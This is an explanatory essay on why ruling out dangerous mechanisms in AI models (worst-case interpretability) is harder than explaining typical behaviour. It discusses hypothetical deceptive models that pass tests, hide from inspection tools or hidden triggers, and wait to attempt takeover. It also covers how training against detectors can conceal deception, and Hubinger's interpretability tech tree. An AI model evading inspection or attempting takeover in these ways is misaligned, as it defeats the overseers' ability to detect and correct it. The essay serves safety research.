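# Worst-case and average-case interpretability of possibly adversarial AI models

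## What is the difference between explaining typical behaviour and ruling out every dangerous mechanism?

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by examining the computation inside it, not only by comparing its inputs and outputs. A neural network is a large mathematical function. Developers design a training process that adjusts a very large set of numbers until the network performs well on examples. The finished network works by methods its developers did not specify and mostly do not know. People want to uncover those methods for scientific reasons, and also because a network might contain a mechanism that would do serious harm in circumstances no test has yet produced.

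Average-case interpretability seeks explanations that account well for a model's behaviour on typical inputs. Ruling out every dangerous mechanism requires worst-case interpretability, which is the ability to say reliably whether a given property or mechanism exists anywhere in a model, however rarely it acts. The two differ more than these definitions suggest, mostly for fairly simple logical and arithmetical reasons that would apply to any complicated machine.

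The field's own account of its aim covers both typical behaviour and the worst case. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, defines understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to accomplish other practical goals. Predicting behaviour on arbitrary inputs is very close to the worst-case demand, but a practical goal can be as modest as fixing one fault.

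### Networks and the tools for examining them

A network's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed once training ends. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes for each input. A language model takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a score to every token that might come next. Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and an MLP block, which processes each position separately. These components add their results to a shared running total, the residual stream, so every component can affect every component downstream of it (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024, *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*).

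Single neurons are poor units of explanation because many respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look instead for features, which are directions or patterns in the activations that stand for something a person can name, such as French text or a year. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a task. One much-studied task is to continue a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) uses this task as an example. To test a proposed circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it by replacing those components' contributions with zeros, or with values recorded on a different sentence. They then check whether the circuit alone still gives the model's answer.

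A probe is a small classifier trained to read one property from a model's activations, for instance whether a sentence is in the past tense. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information, though the model may not use it. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers then try to work out what each feature stands for.

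A probe tests for a concept that somebody chose beforehand, while a sparse autoencoder produces candidate concepts without being given any. A search for chosen concepts cannot rule out mechanisms that nobody thought to look for, and networks do not always use the methods people expect. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small transformer trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. It had learned a method built on Fourier transforms rather than adding and carrying as a person would, and researchers understood this method only in retrospect.

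Much of the interest in worst-case interpretability comes from the possibility of a deceptive model, meaning one that behaves well in training and testing because it understands those processes and is pursuing another aim. Merely producing false statements does not make a model deceptive in this sense. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on work at the Alignment Research Center, Hilton (2025) gives a toy example of a model that works out what year it is on every input. It behaves exactly as its developers want before 2032 and completely differently from then on. Testers can change the dates on the newspaper articles they feed it, but a capable model may notice that other details do not fit and conclude that it is being tested. Even if such a model is unlikely, it illustrates the difficulty, because its dangerous branch contributes nothing to its typical behaviour.

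### Two definitions

Write M(x) for the model's output on an input x, C(x) for the output that the explanation predicts, and d for some measure of the gap between two outputs. Let D be a distribution of inputs, that is, a specification of how often each input turns up. An explanation is accurate to within ε in the average case if

average of d(M(x), C(x)) over inputs x drawn from D ≤ ε

Shi and colleagues define a circuit's faithfulness as the expected value of a comparison between the model and the circuit over the data for a task, so faithfulness depends on the distribution of that data. A circuit for completing years is scored on sentences about years, and the score does not measure what the same components do on other inputs.

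The worst-case claim contains no average. Let B(c, x) stand for "component c does the forbidden thing on input x". The claim is then

for every component c of M and every possible input x, not B(c, x)

This raises two difficulties. First, "component" has to include combinations of components, because a mechanism may run through several parts that are each harmless alone, and even a hundred components form about 10^30 different subsets. Second, somebody has to define B. "Outputs a certain word" is easy to define, but "serves a hidden aim" has no agreed definition at the level of weights and activations, so part of the work is to find out what to look for.

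The two formulas also differ in that the average-case score compares outputs, while the worst-case claim is about what happens inside the model. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation produces the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, where its steps also match the model's internal steps. Matching outputs on a few inputs is weak evidence that the internal steps match. With a single input, according to *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), a circuit could compute a vastly different function from the full model and agree with it only on that input. Testing more inputs rules out more such circuits, but only in the region the inputs come from. Even there, the score can be wrong. In the controlled comparisons of *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026),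 it sometimes ranked a circuit above another that reproduced more of the model's behaviour.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, uses "best-case transparency" for the more modest goal of understanding some chosen parts of a model, without making any claim about the rest.

### What "worst case" can range over

Researchers use "worst case" for demands that differ a good deal, and a method can meet one of them while leaving the others untouched.

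Some worst-case claims are about every part of a model. Such a claim has to hold however the parts are combined or removed, and researchers can test this by letting an adversary choose the ablations that most damage the explanation. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) presents a method for splitting a language model's weights into components. It treats some of this robustness as necessary because, without it, explanations of separate parts do not add up to an explanation of the whole. Complete robustness may be too much to ask, however, because the adversary can exploit random interference in circuitry the model is not using and so break a decomposition that most people would accept as correct. The paper suggests requiring robustness only against ablations that someone might realistically perform. That seems sensible for understanding and editing a model, but the worst-case claim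 then no longer covers every case.

"Worst case" may also refer to inputs. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso tested published circuits by looking at where each one departed furthest from its model, rather than at the average departure. One circuit covers a task in which two people go somewhere, one gives the other an object, and the model has to name the recipient. They measured the gap between circuit and model with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Across a million pairings of a test sentence with a second sentence that supplied the replacement values, the mean gap was 5.15 and the largest was 14.64. Many of the worst cases involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest, as a plausible hypothesis, that components outside the circuit are inactive in ordinary sentences and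 become active in romantic ones, but they did not trace those components. If the hypothesis is right, this is a harmless example of what worries people, a mechanism that an explanation leaves out because it is rarely active.

The largest gap in a sample can still be smaller than the largest gap across all inputs. According to the same paper, about 31,000 random inputs are enough to put an upper limit on the 99.9th percentile of the gap with 99.9% confidence. That limit does not cover the most extreme 0.1% of inputs, which would include a rare trigger.

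Finally, the worst case can range over the models that training might have produced. Researchers validate an inspection tool on models whose properties they already know, then want to use it on a model whose properties they don't know. They would like to claim that, for every model in a certain class, if the tool finds no dangerous mechanism, there is none. The hard cases are adversarial models, whose internals tend to defeat inspection, either through the model's own strategy or through training pressure. Faults in ordinary models have no particular reason to be where the tool can't detect them, so a tool with a good record on ordinary models may work badly on adversarial ones.

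In practice, work can meet one of these demands without meeting the others. The circuit study looked for the worst inputs, but only for single circuits on narrow tasks in small models. Similarly, someone could trace every part of one network and learn little about whether the method would work on the next. Hilton's 2032 model raises all of the difficulties together, because the branch could be in any part of the network, respond to inputs that nobody can construct, and belong to a model that conceals it.

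### One input in a billion

Suppose a model behaves properly except on one input in a billion, where a separate mechanism takes over and does something catastrophic. An explanation that describes everything about the model except that mechanism would be 99.9999999% accurate when averaged over inputs, even though it omits the mechanism that makes the model dangerous.

Other measures of the gap hardly help. The omitted mechanism can shift the average by at most its frequency times the gap it causes. If that gap were 14.64, the largest that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso observed, the average would move by about 0.000000015. If the measure had no upper limit, a large enough gap could in principle move the average noticeably. But researchers estimate the average from a sample, and a million random inputs have only about one chance in a thousand of containing the trigger, while a billion would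 still miss it 37% of the time.

Even a very high average-case score doesn't guarantee a good worst-case score, because the average weights each error by how often it occurs, and a rare error can be more dangerous than a common one. An explanation with a mediocre average might still rule out a dangerous mechanism if all its errors were about something harmless, such as the choice between two synonyms.

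Testers could also run the model many times without trying to explain its behaviour. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. Since ln(1 − p) is nearly −p when p is small, n clean runs give a 95% upper limit of roughly 3/n on the failure rate. Drug safety specialists call this the rule of three and apply it to side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* stresses that the absence of an adverse event from a trial does not imply that the drug never causes it.

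For a model with a million clean samples, the upper limit on the failure rate is three per million, which still allows about 3,000 failures in a billion uses. Testers would need three billion clean samples to lower the limit to one in a billion. The real rate may be lower than the limit, and may well be zero, but a model with a failure rate of three per million would pass the million-sample test one time in twenty.

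All of this assumes that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs the model receives in use. Hilton's main reason for caring about tiny probabilities is that they can rise a great deal when the distribution shifts.

The 1993 Pentium processor shows how much an error rate can depend on the inputs. Its division circuit used a lookup table in which five entries that mattered were wrongly blank. Pratt (2005), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, puts the error rate on random numbers at one in nine billion divisions, and Intel estimated that the average user would meet an error once every 27,000 years. Pratt then tried whole numbers below 100 with one millionth subtracted, roughly what a small rounding error might produce. On those, a relative error of at least one in a million occurred about once every 400 divisions. Changing only the distribution of inputs had raised the error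 rate more than twenty-million-fold.

A deceptive model's behaviour depends on the difference between testing and use, so failures that appear only in use would not be bad luck. Some triggers cannot practically be found by sampling. A hash function is quick to compute but very hard to reverse, so if a model misbehaves only when its input hashes to a long string of zeros, testers may have no practical way of finding such an input. Someone who read the model's internals might still see the branch that causes the misbehaviour, without ever knowing which inputs trigger it. This is probably the best argument for looking inside a model instead of testing it harder, and it also motivates attempts to estimate the probability of rare failures from the weights without sampling.

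### Why absence is harder to show than presence

One example is enough to prove that a mechanism is present. If a researcher finds the 2032 branch, traces it from the date features to the output, and shows that removing it removes the behaviour, they have proved that the branch exists, even if they don't understand the rest of the network.

No single example can show that a model has no dangerous mechanism. That claim covers every part of the model, including parts nobody has explained yet, so it is only as well supported as the explanation of the least understood part. Even if 99% of a transformer's components are explained, the other 1% can still affect the output through the residual stream. A failed search for a dangerous mechanism is evidence of absence only to the extent that the search would have found the mechanism if it existed.

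*Missing data as data* includes a parallel case in which 99% of a city's residents report no burglary. From this we can conclude that burglary is rare there, but not that there was none. Even the conclusion that burglary is rare assumes that the residents answered truthfully, and that assumption is in doubt when the answers come from a model that might be adversarial.

Proving that a system lacks a mechanism does not always require understanding the whole system. In ordinary software, a program that cannot open a network connection cannot send an email, and a programmer can sometimes establish this without following the rest of the code. This works because software tends to have named parts with narrow connections between them. The components of a trained network are unnamed and all write to the same stream, so it is much less clear where to look for a similar bottleneck.

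Where no shortcut exists, the remaining option is to examine every part of the system, which the Pentium shows can be useful but laborious. For *Intel's $475 million error*, Shirriff (2024) photographed the chip, recovered the pattern of transistors under a microscope and used it to rebuild the full table of 2,048 entries. Intel had said that five entries were missing. Shirriff found sixteen, eleven of which had no effect, correcting a public account that was still incomplete after thirty years of attention. But that table was small, and mathematics determines the correct value of each entry. A language model may have billions of weights, with no known correct values to check them against.

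Pratt argued from the same fault that engineers do not write tests for parts of a system they believe are unreachable, so even a test suite designed to exercise every reachable part will miss the parts they were wrong about. He thought random tests were more likely to find faults in those parts. He was harsher about proofs checked by hand, which he thought build false confidence, because people who believe they have already verified a design see little value in checking it again by machine. An interpretability result with a very high average score could have the same effect on the people who rely on it.

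## Why would having only one try call for worst-case interpretability?

Intel missed the Pentium's fault in its own tests, learned of it after the chip had gone on sale, and could still replace the faulty chips. Much of engineering depends on second chances like this. The usual argument for worst-case interpretability is that a sufficiently powerful AI might not allow one. Set out as premises, it goes roughly as follows:

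1. Nobody could correct the first serious failure of a sufficiently powerful AI.
2. A deceptive model behaves well until it can succeed, so tests of its behaviour do not separate it from a safe model.
3. Ordinary engineering finds the faults it has missed when those faults cause failures.
4. With a sufficiently powerful AI, that feedback would come too late to use.
5. Inspection therefore has to find the fault beforehand, wherever in the model it lies.

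Different people contributed the parts of this argument, and some who accept that there is only one try reject its conclusion. The premises also support only a weaker conclusion, unless one adds an assumption about how deceptive models respond to the tools used to inspect them.

### The premise of a single try

The best-known argument that there is only one try comes from *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI) by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky argues that developers have to get alignment right, which roughly means giving an AI aims that are safe for people, on the "first critical try". This is the first time they run an AI so capable that a misaligned one would kill everyone. They can learn many things beforehand from weaker systems whose failures people survive, but nobody would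 be left to learn from a failure on the critical try. He thinks that with unlimited retries, people would work out which ideas work within a hundred years.

Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, places the first critical try at the first point, if there is one, when AIs could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. Developers could try to avoid reaching that point by ensuring that no single AI ever holds that power, but this would get harder as capable AIs spread through the economy, since many of them together might have that power even if none had it alone.

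Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the premise in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by dividing AI development into a Before and an After. In the Before period, according to a passage that a commenter quotes in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, an AI can neither kill everyone nor resist changes to its goals. In the After period, it must never try to kill everyone, because it would succeed. The book's online supplement compares this to testing whether your co-worker Bob should be a national dictator by first making him the mock dictator of a town. Bob's good behavior while the townspeople are watching and can still beat him up isn't much evidence about what he would do with an army.

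Keeping some means of correcting an AI later may not give its developer a second try, because the means of correction can itself fail. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, Yudkowsky gives the example of the Viking 1 lander, which NASA's engineers had built to accept software updates by radio from Earth. In 1982 they sent an update to protect its battery and accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. This cut the radio link, which was their only way to correct the mistake, and they never regained contact. An AI that resists changes to its goals would raise the same difficulty, and its resistance would be deliberate.

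### Why tests and ordinary engineering might not be enough

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is deceptive. If a deceptive model can predict what the testers are looking for, it will pass every behavioural test, just as a safe model would. Because both kinds are equally likely to pass, the chance of deception is still 20% after a pass, and more tests of the same sort won't lower it. Yudkowsky makes the general point in *AGI Ruin* that an AI that understands its situation can choose outputs that mislead people, even about whether it has that understanding.

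This calculation depends on the deception being perfect. Sam Marks, an alignment researcher quoted in a comment on *Irretrievability*, thinks that AIs may behave deceptively before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to learn. Similarly, an alignment researcher in the discussion of the book finds it highly unlikely that a series of models would hide their intentions successfully every time while still failing at other tasks. These are good reasons to expect behavioural tests to catch some deceptive models, but weaker reasons to expect them to catch the most capable ones.

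The claim about engineering also needs qualifying. Ordinary engineering achieves high reliability but seldom perfection, which is acceptable partly because the first failure is usually survivable. Still, people sometimes get complicated things right the first time. Carlsmith gives the moon landing as an example, and attributes such successes to work in lower-stakes settings that resemble the real one closely enough to teach the necessary lessons. So people may still be able to succeed without feedback from catastrophic failures, but success then depends heavily on how closely the safe setting resembles the dangerous one.

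The loss of NASA's Mars Observer shows that even a close resemblance between earlier trials and the real attempt can be insufficient. Its engineers had experience from earlier probes and understood the physics very well, but they lost contact three days before the probe was due to enter orbit. According to Yudkowsky, the best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during the eleven-month flight, collected in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted. No test on the ground would have reproduced exactly those conditions. Researchers understand the internals of language models much less well than NASA understood the probe's fuel lines.

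### How inspection could supply the feedback

Hubinger's case for interpretability starts from the same worry. He argues that if developers can't observe how their training choices affect a model's internal structure, they have to get that structure right on the first try. He is very sceptical that humanity can get almost anything right on the first try, because unforeseen difficulties are bound to arise. With good enough tools, developers could train a model, see a deceptive mechanism forming, change the training and look again, so they could learn from mistakes in models that had not yet harmed anyone. Hubinger has set out eight levels of progress towards such tools.

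In this version of the argument, research could restore the missing feedback. This version is probably the most natural way to get from the premise of a single try to a demand for interpretability, and it explains why the demand covers the whole model. A developer who can see only some components gets feedback only about those, and a deceptive mechanism could form in the rest or in the way the visible components interact.

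Yudkowsky accepts the premise but expects much less from interpretability. He writes in *AGI Ruin* that diagrams of where a transformer directs its attention don't help answer the question "So was it planning how to kill us or not?" He thinks even a correct answer would not be enough. Researchers could know that a medium-strength model is planning to kill people and still not know how to build a stronger model that isn't, and if one company refuses to run the model, another may destroy the world two years later. He and Soares conclude that researchers should stop rushing to build more capable AI, which would avoid the single try.

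The argument for inspection therefore depends on an assumption that its short form omits, which is that developers go ahead with a powerful model and rely on its aims being safe. They could also limit what the model can do. Carlsmith, who calls the central difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes", treats control over an AI's motivations and control over its options as separate lines of defence. The more effectively developers can limit an AI's options, the less they need to rely on controlling its motivations.

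### What a clean inspection is worth

Keep the 20% chance of deception, and suppose that an inspection catches 95% of deceptive models and never raises a false alarm. A model can pass because it is safe, which has probability 0.80, or because it is deceptive and the inspection missed it, which has probability 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01. The chance that a model which passes is deceptive is then

0.01 / (0.80 + 0.01) ≈ 0.012, or about 1.2%

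This is about a sixteenth of the original 20%, so even a fallible inspection is well worth doing. Whether 1.2% is low enough depends on what happens after a miss.

Out of 1,000 such models, the inspection stops 190 of the 200 deceptive ones, and developers release the ten it missed along with the 800 safe models. If failures are correctable, those ten do some damage, perhaps serious, before the developers withdraw them. The developers can then study what was missed and improve the inspection, so the share of released models that are deceptive should fall below 1.2% in later batches.

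If the first failure can't be corrected, the developers can't learn from the ten misses, because the first deceptive model they miss ends the process. The 800 safe models don't make up for it. On the pessimistic assumption that a deceptive model would kill everyone, a single release with a 1.2% chance of being deceptive has an expected death toll of about 100 million people.

Developers can lower the figure by improving the inspection. The table shows what share of deceptive models the inspection would have to catch, and how many deceptive test models it would have to catch without a miss before developers could claim that catch rate with 95% confidence. The last column uses the rule of three from drug safety.

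| Deceptive models caught | Chance that a model which passes is deceptive | Deceptive test models needed, with no misses |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.2% | 60 |
| 99.6% | 0.1% | 750 |
| 99.9996% | one in a million | 750,000 |

Making 750,000 test models seems infeasible, at least if each takes real effort, though making 60 seems feasible. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that interpretability will become highly reliable. The last column also depends on the test models resembling the real one, which is uncertain if the real model hides its aims.

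### From a low chance of a miss to no miss at all

None of these figures requires an inspection that never fails. If a failure can't be corrected, it makes sense to demand a very low chance that the inspection misses a fault. How low depends on what people stand to gain from the model and on the alternatives. The argument's conclusion is stronger, because it requires the inspection to find the fault wherever it lies.

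Yudkowsky asks for far less than certainty. He would accept a powerful AGI that did some great and necessary task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. A figure of 1.2% would easily meet that standard, but he thinks nobody is close to meeting it.

The gap between the two demands is easier to see in symbols. Let P(m) be the probability that training produces a particular deceptive model m, given that it produces a deceptive one, and let miss(m) be the probability that the inspection fails to catch m. Then

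chance of a miss = sum of P(m) × miss(m) over all deceptive models m

This is an average, so it can be tiny even if the inspection misses some models every time, as long as training hardly ever produces them. "No miss in any possible model" means that miss(m) is zero for every m. The more harm a failure would do, the lower the average people should tolerate, but even a very low average doesn't guarantee that the inspection works on every possible model.

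The assumption that P(m) depends on the inspection closes the gap between the average and the worst case. If deceptive models tend to end up in the inspection's blind spots, P(m) shifts towards the models most likely to evade it. In the extreme case, where some process reliably finds any blind spot that exists, the average chance of a miss equals the worst-case chance. That chance can then be low only if the inspection has no blind spots.

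The model could cause such a shift by working out how people will inspect it and hiding its plans. The developers could also cause it through training. Yudkowsky warns that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts makes some thoughts more aligned and others merely harder to detect. Suppose developers respond to each alarm by changing the training until the alarm stops, and half of these changes remove the deception while the other half only hide it. Of the original 20% of models that were deceptive, the inspection caught nineteen percentage points and missed one. After the changes, every model passes, and 1 + 9.5 = 10.5% of them are deceptive. If the developers had instead discarded every model that raised an alarm, 1.2% of the remaining models would have been deceptive.

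The 50% in this example is invented, and nobody knows the real proportion for a capable model. The extreme case is probably too pessimistic for today's models, since a process needs some information about an inspection before it can exploit the inspection's blind spots. Even a very adversarial model has to be one that training could produce, so the inspection doesn't need to cover every mathematically possible network. Similarly, Carlsmith argues that an AI has to behave safely on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet, not on arbitrary ones. If we have only one try and make realistic assumptions about adversaries, the inspection should therefore have no blind spots that the model or its training would be likely to find. This is still a worst-case requirement, but over a smaller class of models.

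### Does gradual progress restore the feedback?

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, agrees with Yudkowsky that alignment has to be right on the first critical try. But in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) rejects Yudkowsky's further conclusion that nobody can learn about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Researchers already have toy models of alignment failures and standards for interpretability that they can't yet meet, and they can use both to check whether their methods are improving. He also thinks they can study in advance how an AI might change its behaviour to look aligned.

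Christiano expects developers to keep training their systems as intelligence gradually increases, without a drastic leap from weak to strong. In *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a discussion of how Yudkowsky's list has held up, one participant points out that alignment methods only have to carry over from roughly GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, then to the next model, and so on, rather than all the way from GPT-3 to GPT-5.4. If each step is small, an inspection tool that worked on the last model has a good chance of working on the next, and its developers can repair it when it starts to fail.

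Yudkowsky replies in *Irretrievability* that he never denied that people can learn from weaker AIs. His analogy is that the French learned a lot from the First World War and built the Maginot Line, but the German army came through the Ardennes. The German battalions crossed the border one after another, in a continuous process, and France still had no time to rebuild its defences. A participant in the discussion of the book applies this to monitoring, arguing that developers may improve their monitoring after many failures, but its final test comes only when an AI can actually take over. If the monitoring fails that test, they can't improve it and try again.

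Continuous growth in capability can also produce a sudden change in behaviour. Suppose that over ten generations of models, the chance that an attempted takeover would succeed rises smoothly from almost nothing to 95%. A patient deceptive model that acts only above 90% would behave well through most of that rise and then attempt a takeover. An impatient one might act at 10% if it expects its developers to replace it soon, which would give them a warning. Gradual progress therefore helps much more against impatient models than against patient ones, and nobody has good evidence about which kind training would produce.

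How much the gradual view helps also depends on how much developers learn at each step. In a reply under *Irretrievability*, Marks describes a series of capability levels, each with some chance of irrecoverable catastrophe, which preparation with weaker AIs can reduce. Suppose there are ten such levels, and the first carries the 1.2% risk from the earlier calculation. If developers learn nothing, so that the risk stays the same at every level, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (0.80/0.81)^10, or about 12%. If what they learn halves the risk from each level to the next, the total is about 2.4%, including the full 1.2% at the first level. The difference comes entirely from the assumption about learning, and neither side has determined how much developers would learn.

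The speed of progress also matters, because researchers need time to apply what they learn. A participant in *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* reports, second-hand, that Christiano now gives only a 40% chance to a slow takeoff by his own definition, in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Another participant replies that this is a different question from whether some AI will improve itself from obscurity to dominance within days or months, which he still finds implausible. Even without such a sudden rise, progress could be too fast for researchers to validate a new inspection tool on each generation of models.

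Inspection also involves a step from Before to After. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book grants that, with a good enough theory of cognition, researchers could read an AI's mind and predict what state it would enter if it believed it could take over. They could also try to induce that state in the laboratory. But they would have developed and checked the theory on weaker models, and a stronger model's internals may be different. The first model that could really take over would also be the first of its kind they had inspected, so they would have to trust their inspection method because they understood why it works, without having seen it succeed on similar models.

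## What steps does the interpretability "tech tree" lay out?

*A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (Hubinger, 2022) describes eight levels of ability, from explaining single components of a model to training the deception out of a deceptive one. The term "tech tree" comes from strategy games, where players have to develop some technologies before others become available. Hubinger presents the tree as his guess about which abilities depend on which others, expects it to be wrong in places, and encourages others to draw their own.

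An arrow from one level to another means that researchers need the first to achieve the second, though it may not be enough. He thinks researchers will probably solve parts of several levels in a messy order, rather than finish one level before starting the next. He also expects progress on the lower levels to speed up work on the higher ones, and this claim drew the most serious objection.

### The two axes

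One axis describes how a tool relates to training. The least demanding tools inspect a finished model. Tools that explain the training process, such as why a certain circuit formed when it did, are harder to build. The hardest to build are tools that are robust to training, which stay accurate when developers train a model on the tool's output. Suppose a tool reports that a model cares about gold coins, and the developers add a penalty to the training objective whenever the tool reports this. If the tool is robust to training, the resulting model won't care about gold coins. Otherwise, the model may still care about them without the tool detecting it.

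The other axis describes how general a claim the tool can support. Best-case transparency covers chosen parts of a model, and worst-case transparency covers all of it. Hubinger divides the worst-case levels by whether the tools must work on deceptive models. He expects it to be easier to progress along the training axis than towards more general claims.

Combining three relations to training with three degrees of generality would give nine levels. Hubinger lists eight because he doesn't count the inspection of a finished deceptive model separately. He suspects that researchers could understand such a model only by watching it form during training, so inspecting it would be about as hard as understanding its training.

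Best-case transparency also differs from average-case interpretability. An average-case score can cover a whole model's typical behaviour, whereas a best-case explanation covers one part of the model and might describe what that part does on every possible input. Best-case transparency is modest because researchers choose which part to explain, and they usually start with the parts that are easiest to interpret.

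In an earlier post, *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger listed three ways to get a transparent model: inspect it, train it to be transparent, or give it a transparent architecture. The tree mostly leaves out architecture because he doubts that it can be enough. *Transparency Trichotomy*, a post comparing the three, supports this doubt. When it appeared, no transparent architecture could compete with ordinary neural networks, and even a readable design may not show how a system works. The post gives the example of an electronic circuit designed by an evolutionary process. One of its logic gates was not connected to the rest, yet the circuit failed without that gate because the design relied on physical interactions that nobody had foreseen.

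### Claims with and without quantifiers

Hubinger explains the difference between best-case and worst-case transparency in terms of logic. Let cat(n) mean "neuron n detects cats". A best-case claim names the neuron, and a worst-case claim has a quantifier, a phrase such as "there is" or "for every":

best case: cat(neuron 10 of layer 8)

worst case: there is a neuron n such that cat(n)

"What does this attention head do?" is a best-case question, while "does X exist anywhere in the model?" is a worst-case question. Researchers need to account for the whole model only if they want to answer "no" to the second question.

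In a footnote, Hubinger relates this to the arithmetical hierarchy, which logicians use to classify statements about whole numbers by their quantifiers. The bottom level, written Σ⁰₀ or Π⁰₀, has no unlimited quantifiers. Σ⁰₁ statements begin with "there is", Π⁰₁ statements begin with "for every", and higher levels alternate between the two. He places best-case properties at the bottom level and worst-case properties at all the levels above.

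The footnote works better as an analogy than as a literal claim. The standard definition allows quantifiers at the bottom level if their range is limited, and a network has a limited number of neurons. "One of these 50,000 neurons detects cats" is therefore a long "or" statement, which also belongs at the bottom level. The real obstacle is the number of cases. At an hour per neuron, one person working full time would need about 25 years to check 50,000 neurons, and at an hour per pair, over 600,000 years to check every pair.

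The cat example also assumes that people already know what counts as a cat detector. Hubinger deliberately includes properties, especially deception, that people would recognise if they saw them but don't know how to elicit with any input.

Hubinger had already drawn the distinction in a 2021 proposal for automating audits of language models. The proposal built on the auditing game, which *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) had described as a way to measure progress in interpretability. In this game, one researcher secretly modifies a network, for example so that it classifies pictures containing both dogs and cats as rifles, and another has to identify the change from the network's internals. Hubinger's version has an attacker, an auditor and a judge. The auditor can examine and run the modified model but doesn't see the original model or the training data.

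In one of Hubinger's examples, the attacker trains a model on text that leaves out transformer-based language models. The auditor notices that the model predicts the Wikipedia article on machine learning unusually badly, then looks inside and finds that it contains no knowledge of transformers. To be sure of this, the auditor has to rule out that knowledge everywhere in the model, which is why Hubinger thought the game would push researchers towards worst-case transparency.

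A commenter on the proposal pointed out that if the specification is as broad as "complete text the way an average human would", every model violates it in countless ways that have nothing to do with the attacker. For example, an auditor might report that the model doesn't know a paperclip is bigger than a staple. Hubinger agreed that he should have said more about this. Finding the one planted fault is therefore a narrower task than finding every violation.

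### The eight levels

| Level | Question | Success | Builds on | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Best-case inspection | What do individual components do? | Researchers can reliably explain most of the main components of most trained models | – | Deception may lie in unexplained parts or in interactions between explained ones |
| 2. Best-case training process | Why did those components develop? | Researchers can explain most of the important training steps and intermediate models | 1 | Explanations still cover only some parts |
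| 3. Best-case, robust to training | Do tools stay accurate when developers train on their output? | For most properties of chosen parts, a model trained to show a property really has it | Probably 2 | Developers can make one part safe without knowing that no part is dangerous |
| 4. Worst-case inspection, non-deceptive models | Does a property exist anywhere in the model? | Researchers get a reliable yes or no for models that aren't evading the tools | 1, probably by way of 3 | Deception may escape, and finding other faults doesn't fix them |
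| 5. Worst-case training process, non-deceptive models | Why did that property arise? | Researchers can see misaligned aims develop and explain why | 2 and 4 | Deception may escape, and developers may still be unable to fix what they find |
| 6. Worst-case, robust to training, non-deceptive models | Can developers prevent a model from thinking in a certain way? | Developers can train a property into or out of the whole model | 3, with help from 5 | The tools may fail if the model becomes deceptive, and somebody has to choose the property |
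| 7. Worst-case training process, deceptive models | Can developers detect deception as it develops? | The tools give correct answers even if the model tries to evade them | 5, extended to deceptive models | Developers may be unable to remove the deception |
| 8. Worst-case, robust to training, deceptive models | Can developers train deception away? | Developers can turn a deceptive model into one that isn't | 6 and 7 together | Somebody still has to decide what kind of model to build |

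Hubinger gives two reasons for starting with individual components. First, people can easily fool themselves about the whole model if they don't know what a thorough explanation of one component looks like. Knowing this also lets them check general claims against particular circuits. Second, researchers could in principle explain every component, one at a time, and then look for the dangerous property directly. In 2022, he saw scale as the only obstacle to this first level. He thought adding researchers might be enough for a few important models, but covering any model quickly would need substantial automation.

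He doesn't think level 1 would do much directly to solve alignment. A deceptive model that knows about interpretability tools might simply avoid thinking about deception very often. Even if researchers found some deception by luck, changing the training might only hide it. The indirect benefits could still be large, and he cites Nanda's suggestion that researchers who can see why a model gave a misaligned answer will make faster progress on alignment in general.

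His main example of understanding training is the finding by Olsson and colleagues that induction heads form during an abrupt change in the training of essentially all transformer language models. Induction heads are attention heads that complete repeated patterns, so if the text contains A followed by B and then A again, they predict B. Researchers can use results like this to learn when a mechanism appeared, which they couldn't learn from the finished model alone.

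Understanding training could help researchers build tools that are robust to it. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, adjusts the weights in many small steps, each meant to improve a score. If the score includes a tool's output, a step can improve it by really changing the model or by exploiting a flaw in the tool. The tool may give the same output in both cases, but researchers who understand why the step changed a certain weight could tell them apart.

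Hubinger proposes a small experiment on this. Researchers have a measure associated with copying heads, which are attention heads that copy earlier tokens. They could train a small model whose heads all count as copying heads by that measure, then check whether the heads only copy or also perform other operations that the measure misses.

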